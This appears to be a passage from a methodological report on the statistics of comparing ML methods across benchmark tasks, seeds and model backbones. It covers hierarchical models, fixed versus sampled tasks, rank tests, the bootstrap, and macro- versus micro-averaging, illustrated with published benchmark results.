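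Mixed models can miss the task-by-method interaction if the researcher doesn't include a term for it. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* gives each dataset a random effect for its general difficulty and lets the methods' relative performance depend on measured dataset features, such as the number of observations. It has no random term for other reasons a method might suit one dataset better than another.

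### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A *hierarchical Bayesian model* has the same structure, but adds a *prior distribution* for each unknown quantity, which expresses what values are plausible before seeing the data. It also produces *partial pooling*, which moves each task's estimate towards the overall mean. In the simplest case:

pooled estimate = overall mean + w × (task mean − overall mean)

w = task variance / (task variance + seed variance / number of runs)

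For method A's scores, w is 0.9995, so pooling raises task 4's mean of 31 by less than 0.02 points. Pooling has more effect on B's lead over A, where w is 0.94 and the estimate for task 1 changes from −2 to −1.7. Pooling changes estimates most when tasks are alike and data are scarce.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of such models from the UK AI Security Institute. The accompanying Python package, also called HiBayES, works with logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool. How much the method adds varies across the paper's examples. In a comparison of GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks, the hierarchical model found differences on the same two as ordinary t-tests did.

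In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Luettgau and colleagues criticize the overall mean because the reasoning items dominate it. Their own estimate lies midway between the two domain scores, but a plain macro-average would too, so the improvement comes mainly from weighting the domains equally.

With only two domains, as in the same example, the prior can strongly affect the estimate. The model works with *log-odds*, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and its prior gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between domains is below 0.2, but the two observed scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 on that scale. Two domains provide too little data to outweigh this prior fully, so the model will probably understate how much domains differ. Luettgau and colleagues advise checking what data a prior would predict before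 using it.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of items. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. That is useful when each attempt is expensive, but pooling makes estimates more stable by design, so their stability doesn't show that they are accurate.

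Keller and colleagues applied related mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. This gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One has questions about small tables of data, and the other has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently across attempts, but their performance varied more across questions. More attempts per question would therefore help more on the logic task. Because the 22 models were already trained, none of these components measures training variance.

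### When the estimates are unreliable

Estimates of the separate components can still be imprecise. Method A's between-task standard deviation of 25.8 comes from four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from about 15 to 96 if task means are normally distributed. The upper end is impossible for percentages, a sign of how little can be learned from four tasks. In Messing's simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 80–90% of the time when a factor had about three levels. The parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model, raised this to about 95%.

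*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows the problem in a study with at most six language models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds. It estimates a *generalizability coefficient*, the share of variance in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them, at 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. Leaving out one benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and adding back some excluded data lowers it to 0. The model-by-benchmark interaction accounts for about 59% of the random variance, so the models' order could easily depend on the choice of benchmarks.

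Negative estimates are also common in small studies. *Measured or Real?* (2026) cites 1992 work that derives how often they occur. With three models tested on four tasks and normally distributed effects, the estimated seed variance is negative 58% of the time if the true value is zero, and 18% of the time if the seed effect accounts for half the variance within tasks. The first three GlucoPRISM seeds probably give a negative estimate, since their standard deviations of 1.56 per cell and 0.15 for the average imply a seed variance of −0.16. Reveron-Fonseca reports negative estimates as zero, which is common practice, but a zero from three seeds is weak evidence that there is no shared seed effect.

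Seed variance can also differ greatly between tasks, which a single within-task variance doesn't show. Method A's tasks all have the same seed standard deviation, but in Zhou and colleagues' study the standard deviations ranged from 0.07 to 18.2 points. In the named-entity study, the seed standard deviation for individually trained XLM-R averaged 1.24 points, with a standard deviation of 3.53 across datasets, so a few datasets must have been extremely noisy. Besides the gap between HellaSwag and MMLU, Haupt and colleagues found high noise per item on PIQA and ARC-Challenge and low noise on CommonsenseQA and MathQA. When every task has the same number of independent runs, pooling the variances still gives a valid standard error for the macro-average, but the pooled variance may not describe any individual task.

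Finally, each component's share of the variance depends on the scale of the scores. Messing had three language models judge whether 141 AI responses were safe, using five prompts, three temperatures and eight repetitions. Disagreement between judges about particular responses made up 44% of the variance on the ordinary 0-to-1 scale and 87% on the log-odds scale. About 94% of the responses were safe, and log-odds stretch differences near the ends of the 0-to-1 scale. Judge disagreement was the largest component on both scales, but the percentages can't be compared across scales.

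## Are the tasks fixed, or a sample of the tasks one cares about?

Even after we subtract seed noise, method B's lead over method A varies between tasks, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Whether the error bar should include this variation depends on whether the tasks are fixed or sampled. Tasks are *fixed* if these four are the only ones we care about, so that repeating the study means training new models on the same four. They are *sampled* if they represent a wider population, in which case a repetition would use four other tasks of the same kind.

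### Two tests of B's lead

B leads A by 2.75 points on the macro-average. With K tasks and N runs per method on each task, the two readings give different variances for that lead:

variance with fixed tasks = (seed variance of A + seed variance of B) / (N × K)

variance with sampled tasks = variance of the leads on individual tasks / K

With fixed tasks, the variance of the average lead is 2/12, so its standard error is 0.41 points. With sampled tasks, the four leads of −2, 3, 5 and 5 points have a variance of 10.9, so the standard error of their average is √(10.9/4) = 1.65 points.

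| | Fixed tasks | Sampled tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What a repetition changes | Seeds | Tasks and seeds |
| Standard error of the lead | 0.41 | 1.65 |
| Lead divided by standard error | 6.7 | 1.67 |
| Degrees of freedom | 16 | 3 |
| 95% interval | 1.9 to 3.6 | −2.5 to 8.0 |

Both results are correct. B's training method almost certainly has the higher average on these four tasks, but the data don't establish whether it would also have the higher average across other tasks of this kind. The wide interval is mostly due to having only four tasks, and it is not evidence that the methods are equally good.

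The 1.65 already includes seed noise, because each task's lead comes from a finite number of runs, so there is no need to add the 0.41. With unlimited seeds, the standard error for fixed tasks would fall to zero, but the one for sampled tasks would fall only from 1.65 to 1.60.

Even if the tasks are fixed, their questions can be a sample. The 6.7 applies only to the questions in the four test sets. By Wang's rule of thumb, the noise in the macro-averaged lead from the choice of questions and from decoding is about 1 point. For new questions from the same four tasks, B's lead is therefore only about 2.5 standard errors.

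### The case for fixed tasks

Designers choose the tasks in a suite because the data are available, or because the tasks are well known or hard for current models. They don't draw them at random from a list of all possible tasks, and usually no such list exists. Calculating a standard error for "new tasks" therefore means treating the suite as a random sample from a population that nobody has defined.

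Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat tasks as a sample, but they acknowledge that independent draws from a population are a modelling assumption, which the way a benchmark is built does not guarantee. Hand-picked or related tasks may need a different model, and extra attempts at the same tasks can't correct an unrepresentative mix. Their "tasks" are single problems for an AI agent, which this report calls items, but the same argument applies to whole datasets.

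Some readers, such as a company that sorts the same four kinds of document every day, care only about the listed tasks. More runs can make the estimate as precise as these readers need. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error of the success rate was 0.020 for those 20 tasks and 0.073 for the population they were sampled from.

### The case for sampled tasks

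Papers rarely limit their claims to the tasks tested. A typical claim is that a method improves fine-tuning, or that one model is better at programming, with the datasets serving as examples. An interval of 1.9 to 3.6 points is too narrow for such a claim because it doesn't account for how the result could vary with a different choice of datasets.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) showed that choosing different tasks could substantially change how methods rank against each other. The choice of tasks also mattered in Sälevä and colleagues' draws of 10 datasets out of 61, where some clear differences between models disappeared.

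One example is *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents design optical components and circuits and receive a score between 0 and 1 for each design. It has 16 open-ended design tasks and 10 tasks that involve rebuilding a published device.

| Model | Design (16 tasks) | Rebuilding (10 tasks) | All 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.429 | 0.347 | 0.397 |
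| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.393 | 0.399 | 0.395 |

If the benchmark had 15 design tasks and 11 rebuilding tasks with the same averages, GPT-6.1 Sol would be ahead, so the order of these two models depends on the chosen mix of tasks. The overall gap of 0.002 is too small to matter, though, and each model ran only once per task, so part of the reversal between the two task families may be noise.

Momeni and colleagues also calculated both kinds of interval from three runs of Sonnet 5.5 on all 26 tasks, which had a mean score of 0.316. The 95% interval is 0.305 to 0.326 with the tasks held fixed, and 0.230 to 0.400, eight times as wide, with the tasks resampled as well. Much of that width comes from differences in task difficulty, which a paired comparison would largely remove.

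A hand-picked suite generally represents other tasks less reliably than a random sample of the same size would, so the lack of random sampling is a weaker reason to treat the tasks as fixed than it may seem. If B's lead has a standard error of 1.65 under random sampling, the true uncertainty about new tasks is probably larger, yet treating the tasks as fixed leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks altogether. Someone who rejects the sampling assumption should therefore limit the claim to the listed tasks, rather than keep the general claim and report the smaller error bar.

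### Demšar's tests treat each dataset as one observation

Treating the tasks as a sample has a long history in machine learning. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended tests that take the dataset as the unit of analysis. Each method gets one score per dataset. Extra runs make that score more accurate but don't count as extra observations. The two main tests he recommended use ranks, so they don't assume that the differences are normally distributed.

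To compare two methods with the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, the researcher takes the difference between their scores on each dataset, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the methods are equally good, the two sums should be similar.

B's leads of −2, 3, 5 and 5 get the ranks 1, 2, 3.5 and 3.5. The positive ranks add up to 9 and the negative ones to 1. Four differences can have 16 patterns of signs, all equally likely if the methods don't differ. Four of these patterns are at least this lopsided, so the p-value is 4/16, or 0.25. Even if B had won on all four tasks, the p-value would have been 2/16, or 0.125. With fewer than six datasets, this test cannot reach the 5% level.

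The *Friedman test* compares three or more methods. On each dataset, the best method gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. If R₁ to R_m are the average ranks of m methods over K datasets, then:

Friedman statistic = 12K / (m(m + 1)) × (R₁² + … + R_m² − m(m + 1)²/4)

The statistic is zero when all methods have the same average rank and grows as the average ranks move apart. The formula also works for two methods. A's average rank is 1.75 and B's is 1.25, so the statistic is 1.0, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. When there is an overall difference among many methods, follow-up tests identify which ones differ. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) added more powerful procedures for comparing every pair.

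Rank tests also address a slightly different question, because the size of a large difference hardly affects them. Momeni and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol on the 16 design tasks with two scaffolds, Codex CLI and mini-SWE-agent. The score with mini-SWE-agent was lower than with Codex CLI on eleven tasks, higher on four and the same on one. Two of the four gains were very large, so the average was only 0.014 lower. An ordinary t-test on the 16 differences gives p ≈ 0.8. The Wilcoxon test gives p ≈ 0.2, which is still not significant but reflects the many small losses. The t-test suits someone who cares about the macro-average, but the ranks are more informative about which scaffold usually does better on a task.

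### The stratified bootstrap holds tasks fixed

Research on *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error, mostly took the other route. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples the runs separately within each task. For N runs on each task, it works as follows:

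1. On each task, draw N scores at random from the N observed scores, putting each one back before the next draw. For A on task 1, this might give 92, 92 and 90.
2. Calculate the aggregate, such as the macro-average, from the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Every task appears exactly once in every repetition, so the interval measures how much the aggregate would vary with new runs on the same tasks. It does not include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, no matter how many repetitions there are.

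The procedure also resamples independently within each task, which suits Atari games, where researchers train a separate agent for each game. If each seed produces one model that is evaluated on every task, the researcher should resample whole seeds instead.

With very few runs, the bootstrap interval is too narrow even when the runs are independent. The bootstrap treats the observed scores as the full distribution, which has the same effect as dividing by N instead of N − 1 when computing the variance. With three runs per task, the standard error of B's lead would be 0.33 instead of 0.41.

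Momeni and colleagues' fixed-task interval has this shortfall. They bootstrapped three runs per task, and the interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.0054. The usual formula gives 0.0068 when applied to their published scores for individual runs, so the bootstrap figure is about a fifth too small, as expected.

Resampling the tasks gives a very different result. The researcher draws four leads with replacement from −2, 3, 5 and 5, averages them and repeats. The middle 95% of B's average leads runs from −0.25 to 5.0, and A is ahead in 5% of the draws. The interval is again too narrow. No draw can average more than 5, the largest lead in the data, whereas the t-based interval extends to 8.0. Four tasks are too few for a bootstrap, just as three seeds are.

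### What 100 runs of each Atari agent showed

Agarwal and colleagues tested how many runs a stable result needs on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games in which an agent has only two to three hours of play to learn each game. They trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, for a total of 13,000 trained agents. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs. They repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what a paper with so few runs might have reported.

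Most papers on this benchmark summarized performance by the median score across games, because a huge score on one game can dominate the mean. But the median was very unstable. The confidence intervals suggested that 50 to 100 runs were needed, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assumed were enough. In one test, Agarwal and colleagues compared the algorithm SPR with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100.

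The median is also biased when there are few runs. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by 0.03, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. That difference is more than a third of SPR's improvement over one competing algorithm. The bias arises because noise in the game averages changes which games end up in the middle, so adding more games would not necessarily remove it.

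To check the bootstrap, they trained one of the algorithms another 100 times and counted how often the intervals from small sets of runs contained the value computed from all 200 runs. The intervals were good from about ten runs upward but too narrow with three. Three runs are still common. For example, Ma and colleagues used the stratified bootstrap in 2026 with three seeds on 56 Atari games. Combining many games makes the intervals very narrow, but they are still narrower than they should be, because that shortfall depends on the number of runs per game.

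Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the *interquartile mean*, which pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median, but it can discard whole tasks when they differ greatly in difficulty. For both A and B, the top three of the twelve scores come from task 1 and the bottom three from task 4, so both tasks are dropped. The interquartile means are 61 for A and 65 for B. B's lead rises from 2.75 to 4 points, and the only task on which B loses no longer counts. This figure would mislead a reader who cares about all four tasks equally, however narrow its interval.

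Their results also show that published claims can fail even when the tasks are treated as fixed. Recent papers compared algorithms on the same six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. Once Agarwal and colleagues allowed for variation between runs, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were supposed to have beaten.

### Current papers use both readings

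Papers from 2026 still differ on whether they treat the tasks as fixed or as a sample, and some state their choice clearly. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for comparing coding agents cheaply, gives a range for how far a score might move if the same agent ran again on the same selected tasks. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, instead resamples its tasks and keeps all the results for each task together. It notes that its intervals describe task sampling, given the three runs, and leave out any changes that affect many tasks within a run.

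In other papers, the reader has to infer from a formula whether the tasks are fixed or a sample. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSciBench*, tested whether AI agents that revise their own memory, tools and working methods become better at scientific modelling. Each of four agent systems learned separately from six sets of practice tasks, which produced 24 revised agents. They compared each revised agent with its original version on 20 new tasks, five from each of four sciences, with up to three runs per task.

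The paper's standard error adds up the variance between runs on each task and leaves out the variance between tasks. This treats the tasks as fixed and uses the formula given earlier for independent runs. It is the right choice for testing whether an agent's score on these 20 tasks really changed. But the paper's broader subject is whether experience carries over to new scientific problems, and for that question the 20 tasks are a sample.

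Even with the tasks fixed, the overall changes are hard to distinguish from noise. None of the 24 differences in mean score is as large as two standard errors. The largest is 1.8 standard errors, for a system called SIA-H, whose score fell from 0.518 to 0.501. All six revised versions of SIA-H scored below the original, but the six comparisons are not independent because they use the same original score. If the original scored high by chance in its test runs, all six differences would be too low.

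Some results for single sciences are much clearer, but how clear depends on whether the tasks are treated as fixed or as a sample. After practising on physics tasks, a system called HyperAgents fell from 0.499 to 0.481 on the life-science tasks. If the tasks are treated as fixed, that is a fall of about five standard errors. Xu and colleagues trace part of it to a lesson the agent had stored, that simple smooth models beat complex ones on small scientific datasets. That lesson would help on some problems and hurt on others, and there were only five life-science tasks, so a different five could easily have given a different result. They also found that a system can improve on average while doing worse on most tasks. When another system, EvoScientist, made its largest overall gain, 2.24%, it did worse on 12 of the 20 tasks.

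*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) treats its tasks as a sample from a larger population. The study tested nine language models on 1,000 tasks in language teaching, such as planning a lesson or giving feedback, with three runs each. Each "task" is a single prompt, which this report calls an item. Differences between prompts account for 85 to 92% of the variance in scores.

The leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 85.5% with a standard error of 0.34 points. If the 85 to 92% refers to single runs, holding the prompts fixed would reduce the standard error to between 0.06 and 0.08 points. EvoScientist's original score in RecurSciBench, converted to the same scale, is 50.5 with a standard error of 0.58. The two error bars look alike, but L2-Bench's comes mainly from differences between tasks, which RecurSciBench's leaves out.

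L2-Bench also shows that a benchmark can be fixed at one level and sampled at another. Its designers wrote the prompts to cover 12 teaching skills, and every model was significantly better at some skills than at others. If the 12 skills are a complete list, as Edgell and colleagues intend, differences between them don't belong in the error bar. If the skills are instead examples of a wider set, there are only 12 independent groups of prompts. The standard error for Opus 4.7, calculated from the published analysis of variance, would then be about 1.0 point, which is nearly three times the reported figure and most of the model's 1.4-point lead over GPT 5.4. Testing that lead would require a paired comparison of the two models across the skills.

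## What does averaging over model backbones do to a result?

Method B's lead of 2.75 points over method A comes from a single backbone. Suppose a researcher repeats the comparison on a second backbone, with the same tasks and number of runs, and B trails A by 2.25 points. B's average lead is then 0.25 points. With the tasks fixed, the standard error is 0.41 points for each backbone and 0.29 for the average. The methods differ by more than five standard errors on each backbone, but in opposite directions, so someone who sees only the average would conclude that they are about equally good. More seeds would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't show that the better method depends on the backbone.

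When a method's effect differs between backbones like this, there is a *method-by-backbone interaction*.

### What the average estimates

Researchers test a method on several backbones to check that its gain doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards, describes a case where it did. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics problems with randomly assigned rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers who tested only the Qwen model could have concluded that correct rewards hardly matter.

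The mean gain over several backbones estimates the average effect on those particular models, each counted equally. This is a useful summary if the effects are similar. But most readers will apply the method to one model, and if the effects differ, the mean may be far from the effect on that model.

The backbones are also hard to treat as a sample from a wider population. Researchers usually use only two to five, chosen because they are popular or fit on the available hardware. The backbones are often related, too. One proposed explanation for the Qwen result is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If that explanation is right, a second Qwen model pretrained on the same text would probably show the same gain and add very little independent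 evidence. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question.

Retraining with new seeds would leave most of the spread between backbones unchanged, so the spread is not seed noise. It is also a poor estimate of how much the effect would vary across all models.

### Joint training helped two backbones and hurt a third

In their named-entity study, Sälevä and colleagues compared joint training on all 61 datasets with separate training on each dataset, for each of three backbones. The effect of joint training clearly depended on the backbone. The standard errors below follow from their published effect sizes and cover variation from seeds and test items.

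| Backbone | Gain from joint training (F1 points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Glot500 | +2.01 | 0.51 |
| XLM-R | +1.21 | 0.68 |
| mBERT | −3.60 | 0.36 |
| Mean of the three | −0.13 | 0.31 |

Joint training made a difference to all three models, although the mean gain is close to zero. The gains in the table are averages over resampled scores. The original scores give gains of +1.91, +1.03 and −4.71, and their mean of −0.59 describes the three models no better.

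The 0.31 is calculated by treating the three backbones as fixed and combining their standard errors in the same way that the earlier formula combines the seed standard deviations of tasks with independent runs.

If the three backbones were instead a random sample of multilingual models, the standard error would come from the spread of the three gains. Their standard deviation is 3.0 points, so the standard error is 1.75 and the 95% interval runs from −7.7 to 7.4. This interval is too wide to be useful, and the assumption of random sampling is also doubtful. Glot500 is XLM-R with further pretraining on many more languages, so the study arguably covers two model families rather than three. Giving each family equal weight changes the mean to −1.0, while leaving out mBERT, the oldest of the three, changes it to +1.6, so the sign of the average depends on which models the researchers included.

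The mBERT loss is ten times its standard error, but it did not recur. The scores came from Palen-Michel, Pickering and colleagues (2024), in *OpenNER 1.0*, and a revised version from December 2025 reports new results:

| Backbone | Separate training (F1) | Joint training (F1) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glot500 | 82.10 | 84.89 | +2.79 |
| XLM-R | 83.10 | 84.18 | +1.08 |
| mBERT | 75.69 | 78.33 | +2.64 |

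Most of the change comes from mBERT's joint score, which was 72.60 in the earlier data. Something in the original joint training probably suited mBERT badly, but the revision also added datasets, so the cause is uncertain. The original standard error measures only the variation between runs with the same training procedure and datasets, so even a statistically clear interaction can depend on those choices.

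### Why the gain should be calculated within each backbone

The order of calculation also matters for the revised scores. Subtracting within each backbone first gives an average gain of 2.17 points for joint training over separate training, with a standard deviation of 0.95, and all three gains are positive. A paper could instead average each training condition over the three backbones first and report 82.5 ± 3.6 for joint training and 80.3 ± 4.0 for separate training, where ± is the standard deviation between backbones. These larger standard deviations make the gain look negligible, but they mostly reflect mBERT's lower scores in both conditions, which cancel out when each backbone is compared with itself.

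Both calculations give the same mean gain of 2.17 because the table is complete. With missing results, even the mean can be wrong. Suppose the original experiment had no joint-training result for mBERT. Averaging the available results would give 85.3 for joint training (two backbones) and 81.6 for separate training (three backbones), an apparent gain of 3.6 points. The two backbones with both results gained only 1.91 and 1.03. The apparent gain is larger mainly because the joint-training average leaves out mBERT, the weakest model.

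Calculating gains first also makes it possible to test whether two backbones respond differently. The difference between their gains has a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²). In the original data, the gains for XLM-R and mBERT differ by 4.8 points, or about 6 standard errors. The gains for Glot500 and XLM-R differ by 0.8 points, or about 0.9 standard errors, so there is no good evidence that joint training helped one more than the other. The effects may still differ, but an average of those two gains would be a fair description of both.

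With so few backbones, listing every gain takes only a few extra lines, so there is rarely a good reason to omit them. The average can still be the headline result when the gains have the same sign and differ too little to affect anyone's choice of method. If some backbones gain and others lose, or the gain is large on one and trivial on another, the separate effects should be the headline result.

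### Equal seed numbers do not match runs across backbones

In the named-entity experiments, every backbone used seeds 42 to 51, but sharing a seed doesn't make runs on different backbones a matched set. Seed 42 may give XLM-R and mBERT the training sentences in the same order, but it also sets the initial weights of a new final layer, and those weights act on different internal features in each model. Even with a single backbone, Dodge and colleagues found that an initialization could fail with one data order and succeed with another, so there is little reason to expect a seed that does well on one model to do well on a different one.

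Each seed is therefore specific to one backbone. If results were averaged over backbones for each seed number, the spread of those averages would be arbitrary, as it is for method A's per-seed averages. The standard error should therefore be calculated separately for each backbone, and the standard errors then combined.

Runs can be matched across models, but it takes deliberate work. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect of random rewards depends on the starting model. They used two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model. One came from the end of the main pretraining stage, and the other had trained on 5 billion more tokens of curated, task-focused data. The researchers saved each checkpoint's answers to synthetic arithmetic problems and assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on each saved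 set of answers and rewards, starting from the same initial values for the small matrices that training would adjust. They did this 16 times for each combination. Both checkpoints could use the same starting matrices because they shared an architecture.

| Source of the saved answers | Mean gain, earlier checkpoint | Mean gain, later checkpoint | Best final score, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
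| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The earlier checkpoint started at 2.5% accuracy and the later one at 13.5%. With the later checkpoint's answers, the two models gained 2.9 and 13.7 points, so the average gain of 8.3 points is far from both. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from how the models responded to training, apart from any remaining chance variation.

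That chance variation is large. In the first row, the later checkpoint's 16 runs gained about 72 points in total, and 66.5 of those came from the best run. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, so the overall average of 4.5 has a standard error of at least 4 points and is weak evidence of a difference between the models. The second row is more convincing because the best run accounts for only a fifth of the total gain.

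A backbone's starting score may not predict how much it will gain. Mao and colleagues also found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. After reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Best runs exaggerate what a typical run would achieve, but the contrast is a good reason to test a method directly on each backbone. A model's name may also be too vague to identify the backbone, since "OLMo-2 7B" covers many checkpoints and some of them respond very differently to the same training.

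### Why ZeroMAG's 18 cells are not 18 replications

When backbones agree closely, each one is not necessarily a new confirmation of the result. *ZeroMAG* adds signals such as eye movements and muscle activity to models pretrained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. On average over three backbones and six datasets, it raises balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for each class) by 7.22 points compared with EEG alone. The gains for the three backbones are 7.12, 7.30 and 7.24 points.

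| Dataset | CBraMod | CSBrain | CodeBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISRUC-S3 (sleep) | 7.76 | 7.73 | 7.87 |
| HMC (sleep) | 7.51 | 7.52 | 7.48 |
| MASS (sleep) | 7.74 | 7.85 | 8.01 |
| SEED-V (emotion) | 4.21 | 4.36 | 4.32 |
| EEGMAT (mental effort) | 7.61 | 7.70 | 7.89 |
| FoG (walking difficulties) | 7.86 | 8.64 | 7.88 |

The gains within each row are nearly identical. Given that one backbone gained 4.21 points on SEED-V, the other two results on that dataset add very little information about how well the method works on new datasets. The backbones share the same participants, so an unusual group of people or a set of poor labels would affect the whole row.

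The number of independent cells that would give the same precision depends on the correlation r between the gains of different backbones on the same dataset. For D datasets and M backbones:

equivalent independent cells = D × M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

As the correlation r between cells from the same dataset rises from 0 to 1, the effective number of independent cells falls from 18 to six, the number of datasets. In this table r is about 0.98, so the 18 cells are equivalent to about 6.1 independent ones.

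Treating the cells as independent would give the 7.22 a standard error of 0.32 and a 95% interval of ±0.7 points. Averaging the backbones within each dataset and using the spread of the six dataset averages gives a standard error of 0.59 and an interval of ±1.5. The wider interval is appropriate if the six datasets are a sample. If they are fixed, differences between datasets don't belong in the error bar, but the three backbones still share the same participants, so averaging over backbones would not remove any error from the choice of participants.

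*ZeroMAG* trains a separate system for each of the three backbones. Agreement among their results is evidence that the method doesn't depend on a single EEG model, but it can't replace testing on more datasets.

Results on three further datasets, which the paper reports separately from its headline average, show this clearly. Averaged over backbones, the gains are 11.7 points on CAP, 13.0 on DREAMER and 11.8 on BCI-IV. Their mean of 12.1 is far outside even the wider interval around 7.22. A prediction from the first six datasets would put that mean between about 4.6 and 9.8, allowing for sampling error in the three new ones. Including all nine datasets raises the overall gain to 8.9 points.

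The gains also agree less closely across backbones on the three additional datasets than on the first six. They are 12.8 points for CBraMod, 12.2 for CSBrain and 11.5 for CodeBrain, a range of 1.3 points compared with 0.2 on the first six. CBraMod moves from the smallest gain to the largest.

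## When is macro-averaging better than micro-averaging?

Method B beats method A by 63.75 to 61.0 on the macro-average, but A beats B by 84.6 to 83.8 on the micro-average. Both averages use the same scores from the same runs, and they differ only in how much each task counts:

average = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s is a task's score and w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The macro-average gives each of the K tasks a weight of 1/K, which is 25% in the running example. The micro-average weights each task by its share of the items, which gives 80%, 10%, 8% and 2%.

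The two averages estimate different quantities, so collecting more data would not make them agree. The macro-average estimates the expected score on an item chosen by picking a task at random and then a random item from that task. The micro-average estimates the expected score on an item picked at random from the whole pool, where four out of five items come from task 1.

A leads only on task 1, by 2 points, and micro-averaging raises that task's weight from 25% to 80%. In general:

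micro-averaged lead − macro-averaged lead = sum over tasks of (share of items − 1/K) × lead

This sum is close to zero when one method's lead on a task is unrelated to the task's size. Very uneven task sizes may therefore barely change a comparison, but they can reverse it if one method does better on the large tasks.

### What equal weights cost in precision

If errors on different tasks are independent, the variance of a weighted average is the sum of the tasks' variances, each multiplied by the square of that task's weight.

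For method A, the item sampling error works out as follows:

| Task | Items | Standard error of the task score (points) | Share of macro-average's variance | Share of micro-average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 0.32 | 1% | 59% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.43 | 13% | 19% |
| 3 | 800 | 1.77 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 200 | 3.27 | 67% | 4% |

The standard error is 1.0 point for the macro-average and 0.33 for the micro-average. Two thirds of the macro-average's variance comes from the 200 items of task 4. Most of the difference between the two standard errors comes from the uneven task sizes. If the same 10,000 items were split evenly, with 2,500 per task, the macro-average's standard error would be 0.43.

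Seed noise, by contrast, affects the micro-average more. With three independent runs per task, A's standard error from seeds is 0.29 points for the macro-average and 0.47 for the micro-average. The micro-average depends so heavily on task 1 that lucky or unlucky runs on the other tasks can't offset much of task 1's seed noise.

B leads A on the macro-average by 6.7 times the standard error from seeds. A leads B on the micro-average by 0.8 points, but the standard error from seeds is 0.66 points, so this lead is only 1.2 standard errors. The data show that B has the higher macro-average on these items, but not which method has the higher micro-average.

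### Which is more arbitrary, the item counts or the task boundaries?

Micro-averaging weights each task by its number of items, while macro-averaging weights all tasks equally, so its result depends on how the benchmark is divided into tasks. Macro-averaging is often better when the item counts are more arbitrary than that division.

When tasks stand for distinct abilities, macro-averaging is a better default than micro-averaging, because the number of test items in a task often reflects how easy they were to collect rather than how important the task is. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, analyse VTAB, an image benchmark whose 19 classification tasks have between 711 and 73,728 test images each. Micro-averaging would give the largest task about a hundred times the weight of the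 smallest. Item counts can also reflect how much computation testing takes. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, generally samples 1,000 items from any test set with more than 1,500.

The same problem arises within a task. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, a language model checks the report for each request against a list of requirements. A request's score is the weighted share of its requirements that the report meets, and the benchmark averages these scores with equal weight. Pooling the requirements would have given more weight to requests for which the annotators wrote longer lists.

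If a suite reports a correlation coefficient on one task and accuracy on another, the tasks have no common count of right answers to pool, so a micro-average can't be computed. The scores can still be macro-averaged, although combining different scales causes other problems.

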